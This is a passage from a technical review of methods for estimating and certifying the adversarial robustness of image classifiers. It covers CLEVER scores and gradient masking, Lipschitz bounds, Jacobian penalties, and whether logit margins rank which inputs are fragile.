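Some scores in the experiments are also too high. A true lower limit on the input margin cannot exceed the size of a known adversarial example for that input. Weng and colleagues compared their ℓ₂ scores with the changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. The score was larger than the attack's change for up to 25% of images on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and for up to 4% on ResNet-50 and on MobileNet, a smaller classifier. They describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small.

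The error was larger for a small undefended network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the attack aimed at the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.599, but the attack needed an average change of only 0.262. Under ℓ∞, the ImageNet scores never exceeded the attack's changes, but on Inception-v3 the average score was about a tenth to a fifth of the smallest average change that an attack found.

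### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) replied to the CLEVER paper in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objecting that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER was meant to avoid the overestimates that weak attacks produce by estimating a lower bound on the true distance, but such an estimate can also exceed the true distance.

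His main counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The staircase rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255, which hardly changes an image. It is flat except at the jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and gives the network the maximum score, although an attacker can still fool the network.

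The guarantee covers only functions with a finite L, which a staircase with jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets the theorem's conditions, and the narrower the ramps are, the less likely a sample is to land on one. For a large image the ramps would have to be extremely narrow, because the slope at a sample is nonzero if even one of its pixel values is on a ramp. With 3,072 values and 512,000 samples, each ramp would have to take up less than about a billionth of a step. Common 32-bit numbers can't represent ramps that narrow for most pixel values, so on a computer the ramps would turn back into jumps.

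Goodfellow also argues that because computers round numbers, any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps and, strictly speaking, has no finite L. This is usually harmless, but if a network contains sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, rounding can turn their tiny gradients into exact zeros. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

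Weng and colleagues answered that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect its gradients. They also argued that it samples many points away from the input, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of uninformative gradients. For staircases and similar layers, they used backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the network with the staircase in place but calculates gradients as if the staircase left its input unchanged.

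They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations that hide gradients. The average score against the most likely wrong class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 when they reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the transformations no longer inflated the score. The team added that CLEVER is meant for developers who know how their network processes its input.

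The reply deals with the staircase if the developer knows it is there, but other parts of the objection remain. Using logits avoids saturation in the final softmax but not in sigmoid units deeper in the network. And because the gradient approximation describes the network without the staircase, the guarantee doesn't cover the complete system. For example, the 3-bit transformation turns a pixel value of 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so raising a pixel from 31 to 32 moves the network's input by 32 steps instead of one. An image with many pixels near such thresholds could therefore be more fragile than its score suggests.

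The reply also does not explain the scores that were too high on networks with no masking. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow that CLEVER has a soundness problem, because it gives only a statistical approximation of the lower limit. The theorem itself is correct, and CLEVER remains usable as an estimate, but a high score is not a certificate of robustness.

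### Attempts to measure gradient masking

Goodfellow's point about silent failures would matter less if developers could detect gradient masking directly. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it that take less computation than a strong attack. Earlier work had suggested three warning signs:

- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks with it.
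- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy.

According to Gomes, a large gap between the results of a one-step attack and those of stronger attacks suggests that the gradient at the input points in an unhelpful direction.

The table gives some of his CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller gradient steps within the budget, and AutoAttack is the strongest attack in the comparison.

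| Network | No attack | One step | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial training with one step, failed run | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, strongest setting | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

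In the failed run, the network resisted the one-step attack it was trained on but had no robustness against the other attacks. Gomes found little sign of gradient masking in networks trained to have small Jacobians, even though masking is a likely risk there because the penalty shrinks the gradients that attacks use. However, those networks weren't very robust.

The gap between attacks isn't a reliable sign of masking by itself. The undefended ResNet-18 has a gap of 43 percentage points, but Gomes doesn't count it as masked. A comparison with PGD can also miss masking. For Adversarial Interpolation, the one-step attack and PGD give nearly the same accuracy, yet AutoAttack lowers it by another 34.5 points.

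Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In masked networks it rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell again, so a one-step attack passed over the peak. He therefore proposed the average length of the loss gradient as a measure of masking, and expected it to be larger in masked networks. In Goodfellow's staircase, by contrast, masking makes the gradient zero. An unusually large or small gradient can be a symptom of masking, but a large one can also mean that the network is fragile, so the length of the gradient alone can't distinguish these cases.

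Another of Gomes's measures compares the direction of the one-step attack with the direction that PGD finds. A low similarity suggests that the gradient at the input is misleading. Gomes reports that some of his measures capture the extent of masking. However, comparing directions depends on PGD finding a good one, and the Adversarial Interpolation result suggests that it doesn't always.

### Certified limits on the slope

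A certificate requires an L that is never too small. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. The result is valid because the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their separate constants. It is usually very loose, however, because it is calculated as if every activation function were at its steepest and the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most.

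Even small improvements to each layer's Lipschitz constant multiply across layers. Luo and colleagues correct a published constant for the sigmoid from 1 to 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, that correction alone lowers the product of the layers' constants by a factor of about a million.

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical in general as networks grow. Researchers therefore look for a valid upper bound that isn't much larger than the true value. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) builds on LipSDP, an earlier method that describes the whole network in one large matrix condition. The condition uses the smallest and largest slope that each activation function can have. If it holds for a number F, then 1/√F is a valid L for the ℓ₂ norm. Finding the best F requires solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices,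 and the time this takes grows quickly with depth.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local splits this problem into small ones and solves them layer by layer:

1. Calculate how fast the value entering each neuron can change per unit of movement of the network's input.
2. Multiply this rate by the radius of the ball, which gives the range of values that the neuron can receive.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function within this range.
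4. Use these slopes in a small optimisation problem, which produces a matrix that summarises all the layers so far, and pass this matrix to the next layer.

After the last layer, the matrix gives a valid L for the whole ball. Steps 2 and 3 make the limit local. Suppose a tanh neuron receives the value 3 at the centre of the ball. If that value can change by at most 2 per unit of input movement and the ball has radius 0.5, it stays between 2 and 4. The slope of tanh in this range is at most about 0.07, whereas a global method has to allow for a slope of 1. Narrower slope ranges never make the final limit looser.

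The method has three variants. The most accurate one chooses a separate weight for every neuron, while a faster one uses a single weight per layer. The fastest has an explicit formula for that weight and needs no optimisation. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that all three give valid upper limits under conditions that the common activation functions meet. Numerical solvers sometimes fail, so the software checks the matrix condition at each layer and switches to a simpler variant if it doesn't hold. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so a fully rigorous certificate would also have to account for rounding.

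The largest networks in the main speed comparison had 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons each, random weights, and only five input values. At 40 layers of 100 neurons, the most accurate variant gave a limit more than 10 million times smaller than the one from a version of LipSDP that splits the network into blocks. Xu and Sivaranjani attribute gaps this large to the networks being nearly flat in the chosen ball.

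Another test compared the certified limits with a lower bound on L, the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the ball. In a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, this norm was 0.0015, while the product of the layers' constants was about 30 billion. As the ball shrank from a radius of 5 to 0.0003, the limits from the two more accurate variants fell to nearly 0.0015. The limit from the most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 0.04, and the limit from the faster one at 0.008. The limits are therefore nearly exact for very small balls. For larger balls, the test can't separate real steepness from looseness in the method.

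The computation time grows in proportion to depth, and the variant with the explicit formula takes almost no time. For the large networks, Xu and Sivaranjani limited each calculation to 60 minutes, and all three variants finished within that limit. The split version of LipSDP took a similar time but used three processor cores instead of one.

They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a Jacobian penalty and certified it. It had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They computed one L for all the logits together. The difference between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast as the whole set of logits, so the certified radius is the logit margin divided by √2·L, capped at the radius of the ball. The product of the layers' constants was 236, and the certified radius was on average 6.14 times as large as the radius computed from that product. For a logit margin of 10, the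 product gives a radius of 0.03. A radius 6.14 times as large is about 0.18, which is less than a fifth of the change from switching one pixel from black to white.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local covers only plain feedforward networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future research. The networks it gives proofs for are also much smaller than the ImageNet classifiers that CLEVER runs on, although CLEVER's results are not proofs.

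### Why slopes grow with the size of the image

Theory can also predict how steep a typical network's loss will be before anyone measures it. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that many untrained networks become more vulnerable as the number of input values, d, grows, almost regardless of their architecture. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the slope of the loss is the sum of its absolute derivatives, so the result depends on how this sum changes with d.

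A single neuron shows the main idea. Developers normally choose random starting weights with a variance proportional to 1/d, so that the neuron's output doesn't grow with the number of inputs. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, with the sign chosen to match its weight, changes the output by about

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

The 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy predicted growth in proportion to d because it didn't account for the weights shrinking as d grows.

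The proof for deep networks adds up the effects of all paths from the inputs to a logit. It assumes that each ReLU passes a signal on half the time, independently of the weights, and that no path crosses the same layer twice. The weights must have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and must be independent between layers and uncorrelated within each neuron.

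Under these assumptions, each connection contributes an average factor of ½ · 2/n to the squared derivative, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. This equals 1/n, which is also the probability of choosing that connection in a random walk backward through the network. The probabilities of all walks add up to 1 regardless of the network's depth and width, so the squared length of a logit's gradient is constant on average, apart from a fixed factor for the output layer. If the inputs are connected symmetrically, each of the d derivatives has a size of about 1/√d, as in the single neuron.

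By this result, an untrained network for 224×224 colour images is about seven times as vulnerable to the same ℓ∞ budget as one for 32×32 colour images, because it has 49 times as many inputs. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50. It also doesn't cover trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on each other.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested trained networks by experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds input values but no information. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute derivatives grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this effect, but accuracy began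 to fall at the training strength where the effect nearly disappeared.

They also checked whether first-order theory predicts how well actual attacks succeed. They trained networks on the original CIFAR-10 images with several defences at different strengths, then compared the average length of the loss gradient with the share of images for which PGD could change the predicted class. The points lay almost on a single curve, whichever defence the network used. This is good evidence that average slope tracks average vulnerability for these networks, but it can't be used to infer much about which individual images are vulnerable.

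The changes in these experiments were also very small. They were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range in the comparison of defences and 0.08% in the test of image size, while the common threshold of 8/255 is about 3%. A first-order approximation is more likely to hold for such small changes.

The measured slope also depends on which images are used. As training continued, the average gradient became smaller on the training images but larger on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. A developer who measured slopes only on training images would therefore underestimate how steep the network is on new ones.

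## Studies that compare whole networks

A developer could choose between networks without attacking them if a lower average slope reliably meant higher robust accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average slope correlated with vulnerability across several defences, but only for very small changes to the input. In other studies, which used more network designs and larger changes, the relationship weakened as the attacks got stronger.

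### Sensitivity and ordinary test accuracy

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, one of the first large comparisons, covers thousands of fully connected image classifiers, most of which classified every training image correctly. Its aim was to find out which of these networks would also do well on new, unaltered images, and it involved no attacks.

They calculated two measures around the test images. The first was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities. The second was the number of times a network crosses from one linear region to another, which roughly indicates how often the slope changes. In a ReLU network, a crossing happens when a unit switches on or off, so the team shifted each image sideways in small steps and counted the switches.

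On all four datasets, networks with a smaller Jacobian norm had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The number of crossings showed no general relationship to this gap among 2,160 networks trained on CIFAR-10, because it depends heavily on how many units a network has. In pairs of networks that shared every setting except one, such as whether the training labels were correct or random, the setting that improved performance on new images also lowered the Jacobian norm.

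The Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. The Jacobian of the probabilities also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so part of its relationship with test performance may come from confidence instead of slope.

These results suggest that ordinary accuracy can confound comparisons of robust accuracy, because images that a network misclassifies even without an attack lower its robust accuracy. If networks with small Jacobians have better ordinary accuracy, they will also tend to have better robust accuracy under a weak attack, even if they are no better at resisting adversarial examples. One remedy is to take only the images that a network classifies correctly before the attack and measure how many it still classifies correctly afterward.

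### Penalising the Jacobian during training

A correlation between networks can't establish that steep slopes cause vulnerability, but training a network to have gentler slopes is closer to an experiment. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) took networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them further with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian.

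They justify the penalty with DeepFool's estimate of the distance to a boundary, margin divided by slope. The slope is the length of the difference between two logit gradients. Its square is at most twice the sum of the two squared gradient lengths, and this sum is at most ‖J‖²_F. Therefore

estimated distance ≥ logit margin / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

Halving the norm doubles this lower limit on the linear estimate if the logit margin stays the same. The true distance may be smaller than the limit.

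The table gives their results for handwritten digits. The last column is the average size of the change that DeepFool needed, as a fraction of the image's length.

| Training | Jacobian norm, original images | Jacobian norm, DeepFool images | DeepFool change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.207 |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.342 |
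| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.363 |

After adversarial training, DeepFool needed an 8% larger change to get an image misclassified. The Jacobian norm stayed almost exactly the same on the original images but fell by about a quarter on the images DeepFool had altered. Measuring the norm only on the original images would therefore not have shown the improvement, and measuring it on the altered ones requires running an attack.

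The Jacobian penalty reduced the Jacobian norm by a factor of 4.4, but the perturbation DeepFool needed grew by a factor of only 1.7, probably because the penalty also reduced the logit margins. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor reduces the Jacobian without moving any decision boundary, so a difference in Jacobian norm between two networks may partly be due to the scale of their logits.

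The results for CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence that the penalty helps, because ordinary accuracy hardly changed. It was 88.8% without the penalty and 89.2% with it, while the average DeepFool change nearly tripled, from 0.012 to 0.034 of the image's length. Combining the penalty with adversarial training raised the average change to 0.060.

Theory did not reliably predict which slope was best to penalise. The distance to a boundary depends on the differences between the logit gradients, but penalising those differences gave a DeepFool change of only 0.021 on CIFAR-10. Penalising the Jacobian of either of the two layers before the logits also generally produced less robust networks than penalising that of the logits.

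The results also depended on the type of attack. On handwritten digits, Jakubovitz and Giryes tried an attack that changes one pixel at a time, and found that the Jacobian penalty protected the network less well than a penalty on the loss gradient. They suggest this is because the Frobenius norm relates to the ℓ₂ size of a change, whereas this attack limits the number of altered pixels.

In these tests, the Jacobian penalty generally did better than adversarial training. Gomes later tested both with AutoAttack, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and adversarial training did better. Both the attack and the adversarial training were stronger in his study, so the results don't contradict each other. His most strongly penalised network kept some accuracy and his undefended one kept none, so penalising the Jacobian does seem to improve robustness, but the improvement is modest under a strong attack.

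### 6,466 designs with the same training

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) reports the most extensive test of sensitivity measures across network designs. It uses NAS-Bench-201, a collection of trained networks that researchers use to compare automated design methods. Each network repeats a small cell with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations: a small convolution, a larger convolution, average pooling, a direct copy, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, of which 6,466 are distinct.

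The collection has one set of weights per design for each of three image datasets, all trained by the same procedure without any defence. This avoids a serious problem with studies that mix training methods. Suppose a study includes ten undefended networks and ten adversarially trained ones, and every adversarially trained network is more robust than every undefended one. A measure that separates the two groups but ranks networks at random within each would still have an average rank correlation of 0.53 with robustness. It would only detect adversarial training, which the developer already knows about.

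Jung and colleagues tested the networks with four attacks under ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255:

- the one-step fast gradient sign method
- PGD, with 40 steps
- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 steps

For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over 2,560 images, using random projections. They did the same for a measure of curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives). They then compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A coefficient of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

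On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian norm correlated well with accuracy under the one-step attack and, at small budgets, under the other attacks. The correlation broke down at larger budgets, especially for APGD. The Hessian measure, which includes curvature, behaved similarly. Jung and colleagues conclude that these measures are a good first approach but should be used cautiously as the perturbation grows.

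The good correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. At a budget of 0.1/255, robust accuracy is probably close to ordinary accuracy, which Jacobian norms can predict even if they are unrelated to vulnerability to attacks. The one-step attack and the Jacobian norm both use derivatives at the original image, so they should agree somewhat even at large budgets. This agreement doesn't show that the Jacobian norm can detect adversarial examples that the one-step attack misses.

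The poor correlations at large budgets also need careful interpretation, because undefended networks usually have very low accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255. When most networks' accuracies are close to zero, a few images can decide how the networks rank, and no measure could predict that ranking well. Intermediate budgets give the fairest test because the networks' accuracies still differ clearly.

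Another experiment in the study shows that a network's accuracy under a weak attack is a poor guide to its accuracy under a strong one. Jung and colleagues ran automated searches for the best network, some aiming for high ordinary accuracy and others for high accuracy under the one-step attack. The table gives the best search method's average results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255. The last row gives the highest value in the whole collection for each column, and these values may come from different networks.

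| Search target | No attack | One step | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| One-step accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |
| Highest in the collection | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |

Searching for high accuracy against the one-step attack found networks that were almost the best possible against that attack. Their accuracy against APGD was 23%, less than half the highest available. A sensitivity measure that perfectly imitated the one-step attack would lead a developer to the same networks.

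Even APGD may make some networks look more robust than they are. The version used in the study follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which can vanish when a network is very confident. The study didn't run the other gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, so the robustness ranking that the measures had to predict may be wrong in places.

Network size is another possible confounder, since networks with more convolution weights were generally more robust. But size does not explain all the variation in robustness. Among 408 designs with the same number of parameters, accuracy averaged over all the attacks and budgets ranged from about 21% to 40%.

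Robustness also depended on the dataset. The designs' rankings on different datasets were positively correlated under the one-step attack, but under the multi-step attacks the correlation was near zero or negative. A developer therefore can't measure a design's slopes on CIFAR-10 and assume the result applies to the same design trained on other images.

The networks' rankings under ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, were also mostly uncorrelated with each other. No single score could predict all of them. This fits the earlier result that the average effect of a random change depends on the change's covariance.

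### Ranking four architectures by Fisher information

Zhang and colleagues used their score, the largest Fisher eigenvalue λ_max, to compare three convolutional networks, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ResNet-18, and one transformer, ViT-B-16.

They first rank the architectures theoretically, using the spectral norms of each network's weight matrices to derive an upper bound on the spectral norm of its Jacobian. They conclude from the form of these bounds and the number of layers that DenseNet121 should be the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet-18 and ViT-B-16. They describe this ranking as a trend that training can alter.

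Their formulas don't support this order. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1, their layer counts and eight attention heads give an upper limit of 1 for VGG16, 2,048 for ResNet-18, about 160 million for ViT-B-16 and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet121. By these limits, VGG16 would be the most robust and ViT-B-16 the second least robust. The factor of 2 missing from their main theorem wouldn't change this ranking, because it would multiply every limit equally. Besides, a network with a higher limit can still have gentler slopes.

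They then measured the scores on 500 CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack columns give the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Network | Average λ_max | Average 1/λ_max | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55 | 94.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
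| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29 | 55.95 |

VGG16 was the most robust network under both attacks, although it was second least robust in the theoretical ranking. ViT-B-16, the most robust in that ranking, was the most vulnerable to PGD.

The average of λ_max orders five of the six pairs of networks the same way as the Carlini–Wagner attack (Kendall coefficient 0.67) and four of the six the same way as PGD (0.33). The average of 1/λ_max matches the Carlini–Wagner order exactly. But four networks have only 24 possible orders, so a score unrelated to robustness would match a given order about 4% of the time. Trying two scores against two attacks makes a chance match more likely.

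Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had trained the networks against a different attack, but a real attacker can use an attack that the developer did not train against. The Carlini–Wagner results are also a poor standard of comparison. That attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, yet it succeeded on only 23% of images for ResNet-18, while PGD succeeded on 89% within a budget of 8/255. Adversarial examples therefore existed for many images on which the Carlini–Wagner attack failed, and it probably failed because the team stopped it after 20 steps.

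A comparison of ResNet-18 before and after adversarial training has the same problem. The average λ_max fell by about two-thirds, from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell by a similar proportion. The success rate of PGD fell by only about 13%, to 86.67%, so someone who relied on λ_max would have greatly overestimated the improvement against PGD.

The paper claims a strong correlation between its score and adversarial vulnerability, but its correlation coefficients, which range from 0.80 to 0.95, compare 1/λ_max with a robustness score based on the length of the gradient, image by image. Both scores come from derivatives of the same network at the same input, so their agreement is not evidence that either one predicts attack success.

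### Confidence and the choice of average

The average of 1/λ_max gives enormous weight to inputs that the network classifies confidently. For a two-class network with a logit gap of 30 and a slope of 1, 1/λ_max is about 10¹³. One such image among 500 would add about 20 billion to the average.

This seems to have happened to a lesser degree with VGG16. Its average λ_max is 0.09, which has a reciprocal of 11, but the average of the reciprocals is 97,685.6, so λ_max must have been far below average for a few images. Elsewhere in the paper, VGG16 scores just 1.04 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four architectures. Differences in training may explain the discrepancy, but the score is not a stable property of an architecture if the same architecture can rank last in one comparison and first in another.

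Averaging λ_max avoids these extreme reciprocals but still makes confident networks look more robust. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 2 and a slope of 1 at some input, so that λ_max is 0.105. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the boundary in the same place, 2 units away for a linear network. The Jacobian norm becomes ten times as large, so the network looks more fragile, but λ_max falls to 0.0000002, so it looks about 500,000 times less sensitive. The two measures can therefore rank networks with different confidence levels in opposite orders.

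Comparing scores between datasets is harder still, because the images differ as well as the networks. For ResNet-18, the average λ_max was more than five times as high on chest X-rays as on ImageNet, so the X-ray classifier should have been easier to attack. But the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet images. PGD succeeded on nearly all the images in both datasets.

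The Fisher score didn't save computation in these experiments either. On CIFAR-100, calculating λ_max took 3.2 times as long as running PGD for ResNet-18 and 1.3 times as long for ViT-B-16. A faster algorithm than the one Zhang and colleagues used could change this.

### From networks to single inputs

A measure that ranks networks correctly can still rank the inputs within each network in the wrong order. The table gives a constructed example with two networks and two inputs.

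| | Logit margin | Slope | Linear distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, first input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network A, second input | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Network B, first input | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Network B, second input | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Network A has the lower average slope, 1.5 compared with 3.5, and its inputs are further from the boundary on average. A comparison of whole networks would therefore support the slope measure. But within each network, the input with the steeper slope is safer because its logit margin is larger. An operator who used the slope to decide which predictions to distrust would pick the wrong input in both networks.

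## Studies that rank inputs before an attack

To rank one network's inputs by fragility, an operator needs a score that orders them by input margin. Such a score is hard to test because the true margins are unknown, and attacks give only upper bounds on them.

### How to test a ranking

A fair test has four steps:

1. Score clean inputs that the network did not see in training, before attacking any of them.
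2. Run strong attacks on every input with no limit on the size of the change, and record the smallest change that alters the prediction.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the recorded sizes.
4. Choose a budget, flag the inputs with the worst scores, and count how many of them an attacker can change within that budget. Their share of all the flagged inputs is the hit rate.

The attacks in step 2 should not use the same calculation as the score. DeepFool, for example, begins by dividing the margin by the slope, so a score that does the same will agree with it even on inputs where both are wrong. Gradient masking can also distort a slope measure and a gradient attack in the same way, so that their agreement looks like a correct prediction. Using several attacks, including one without gradients, and keeping the smallest change makes such errors less likely.

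The hit rate depends on how common fragile inputs are. Suppose a score catches 95% of fragile inputs and wrongly flags 13% of safe ones. If half of all inputs are fragile, 88% of the flagged inputs are fragile. If only one in twenty is fragile, the hit rate falls to 28%. If every input is fragile, even a random score has a hit rate of 100%.

### Slope, logit margin and their ratio

If a network is nearly linear between an input and the boundary, the input margin is roughly the logit margin m divided by the slope s. For two inputs,

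m₁/s₁ < m₂/s₂ exactly when m₁/m₂ < s₁/s₂

The logit margin alone therefore ranks two inputs correctly unless the input with the larger margin is also steeper by an even larger factor. Suppose the logit margins are 1 and 3. If the slopes are 1 and 2, dividing each margin by its slope gives distances of 1 and 1.5, so the logit margin gives the right order and the slope gives the wrong one. If the slopes are 1 and 4, the distances are 1 and 0.75, so the slope gives the right order and the logit margin doesn't.

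However, the ratio takes more computation than the logit margin, which needs only one forward pass. The ratio also needs a backward pass, or one for each rival class if the operator wants the nearest boundary. It also fails when the slope at the input differs a lot from the slope further away. Whether the ratio is worth the extra computation depends on how much the slope varies between inputs.

### Margin consistency

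Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the logit margin works alone. They call a network margin-consistent if the input margin d_in and the logit margin d_out put every pair of inputs in the same order:

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for error-free detection at every budget. If a network is margin-consistent, the threshold can be set to the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin. Every fragile input then falls at or below the threshold, and every safe input falls above it. If a network is not margin-consistent, some input has a larger input margin than another but a smaller logit margin. At a budget between their input margins, only the second input is fragile, but any threshold that flags it also flags the first.

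Real networks meet this condition only approximately, so the team measured Kendall's coefficient between the two margins. They used 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, mostly from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They estimated the ℓ∞ input margins by running FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, on all 10,000 test images of each dataset.

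They checked these estimates against AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracies from FAB and AutoAttack differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that FAB usually gets right whether an image's distance is above or below 8/255, but it doesn't verify the exact distances.

The table gives the results at 8/255. AUROC, given as a percentage, is the probability that a random fragile input has a worse score than a random safe one. The last column shows how many safe inputs the operator would wrongly flag when catching 95% of the fragile ones.

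| Networks | Kendall coefficient | AUROC | Safe inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0 to 97.9 | 13 to 33 |
| 13 networks, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4 to 98.0 | 12 to 30 |
| DI0, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 83 |
| XU80, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83 |

A coefficient of 0.82 means that 91% of pairs have the same order under both margins. A single forward pass therefore gives a good ranking for 30 of the 32 networks. The results were similar for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ₂ robustness (coefficients from 0.66 to 0.80) and for five ImageNet networks (0.63 to 0.78 on 1,000 images).

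However, an operator can't assume that the logit margin will work on a new network. XU80 had the third-highest robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks, and in general the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. The threshold needed to catch 95% of fragile inputs also differs between networks. It was 1.2 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 for another. The operator therefore has to attack a sample of images first to check the correlation and set the threshold. This sample can be small, since the team needed only 500 attacked images to accurately estimate the robust accuracy of the strongly margin-consistent networks on the full test set.

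### The two networks that failed

DI0 and XU80 both come from research on enlarging input margins during training, which may have contributed to the failure. However, an ℓ₂ network with a coefficient of 0.66 has a label that suggests it comes from the same source as DI0. If it does, that origin can't be the whole explanation.

When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, the coefficient rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80. The problem must therefore lie mostly in how the feature map stretches distances rather than in the final layer.

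To fix this, they trained a small network, with five layers of 512 neurons, to predict the input margin from the features. They used 5,000 images whose margins they had measured with attacks, keeping 1,000 of these for validation. The coefficient rose to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80. The share of safe inputs wrongly flagged fell from 83% to 51% for DI0 and 33% for XU80.

The features therefore contain information about the input margin that is not in the logit margin. But both repaired scores still correlate less strongly with the input margin than the plain logit margin does in any of the other 30 networks.

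### Why the logit margin can work after adversarial training

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that in margin-consistent networks, the feature map scales distances near each input by a roughly constant factor, at least in directions that lead to the boundary. The slope toward the boundary would then be about the same for every input, so dividing by it wouldn't change the ranking.

They found two correlations that support this idea. Images with larger input margins tend to have features further from those of their nearest adversarial example, and this feature distance correlates with the logit margin.

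Adversarial training might even out the slopes because it penalises any training image whose logit margin an attack can erase within a fixed budget. But limiting the slope does not guarantee that logit margins rank inputs in the same order as input margins. For example, a network whose logit margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance could have one input with an input margin of 0.1 and a logit margin of 0.1, and another with an input margin of 0.5 and a logit margin of only 0.05.

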